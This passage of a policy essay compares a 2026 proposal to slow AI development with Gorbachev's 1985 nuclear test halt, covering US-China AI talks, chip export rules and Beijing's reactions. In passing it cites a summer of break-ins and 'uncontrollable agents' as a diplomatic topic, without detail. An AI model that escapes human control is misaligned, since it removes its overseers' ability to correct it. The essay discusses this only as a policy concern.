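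UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI session. It is unclear whether the session took place. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release requirements could delay dangerous models without either country having to stop training, though the governments would still have to agree on which tests to require.

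Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. A few days before, the senior Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Chinese officials could weigh his statement against the new rules Washington had imposed in November to limit China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad.

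The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If the United States enforced the rules strictly, China could lose almost two-fifths of that computing power. That would matter far more to its AI companies than 11 days without training at OpenAI. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals used in chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The trade truce thus survived a much more hostile step than anything in the slowdown proposal.

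### How far this resembles 1985

Reagan's advisers dismissed Gorbachev's test halt as a stunt and suspected him of trying to hold back American weapons. The Global Times wrote about Amodei's proposal in much the same way. Both rivals stood to gain from continuing their own programs. Each government also proposed an alternative it preferred, with Reagan suggesting a visit to Nevada and Beijing a larger role for the United Nations.

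But the Soviet halt that Reagan's advisers dismissed was much more substantial. It lasted 19 months, whereas Amodei's proposal stopped nothing, and the American president and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected that proposal on the same day. Beijing therefore had better grounds for scepticism than Washington did by 1986. Its response is little evidence of how Chinese officials would read a long and expensive halt ordered by the US government.

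Gorbachev was also trying to pressure a foreign government. The American petitioners appealed to their own government because they wanted it to help slow everyone down. If they succeed, Beijing will have to respond to a decision by the American state, which it has not yet had to do.

The AI dialogue started quickly, whereas the Soviet halt was almost a year old when American and Soviet testing experts first met. The proposal is unlikely to explain the quick start, because Trump and Xi were already due to meet on 24 September and officials had probably prepared the AI talks before Amodei published. The summer's break-ins are a more likely influence, since uncontrollable agents were among the first topics Bessent mentioned. American supporters of limits on AI had hoped to get a slowdown onto the leaders' agenda, but after both governments responded, the Washington Post judged a strict agreement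 unlikely.

There is also much less evidence about what Chinese officials privately think. Historians of 1985 can read declassified papers, including Reagan's secret request for other proposals on testing. For 2026 there are only press briefings, state media and officials' public accounts of private meetings. Chinese officials may be as divided as Reagan's were, and their willingness to discuss AI risks within days of denouncing the slowdown is consistent with that.
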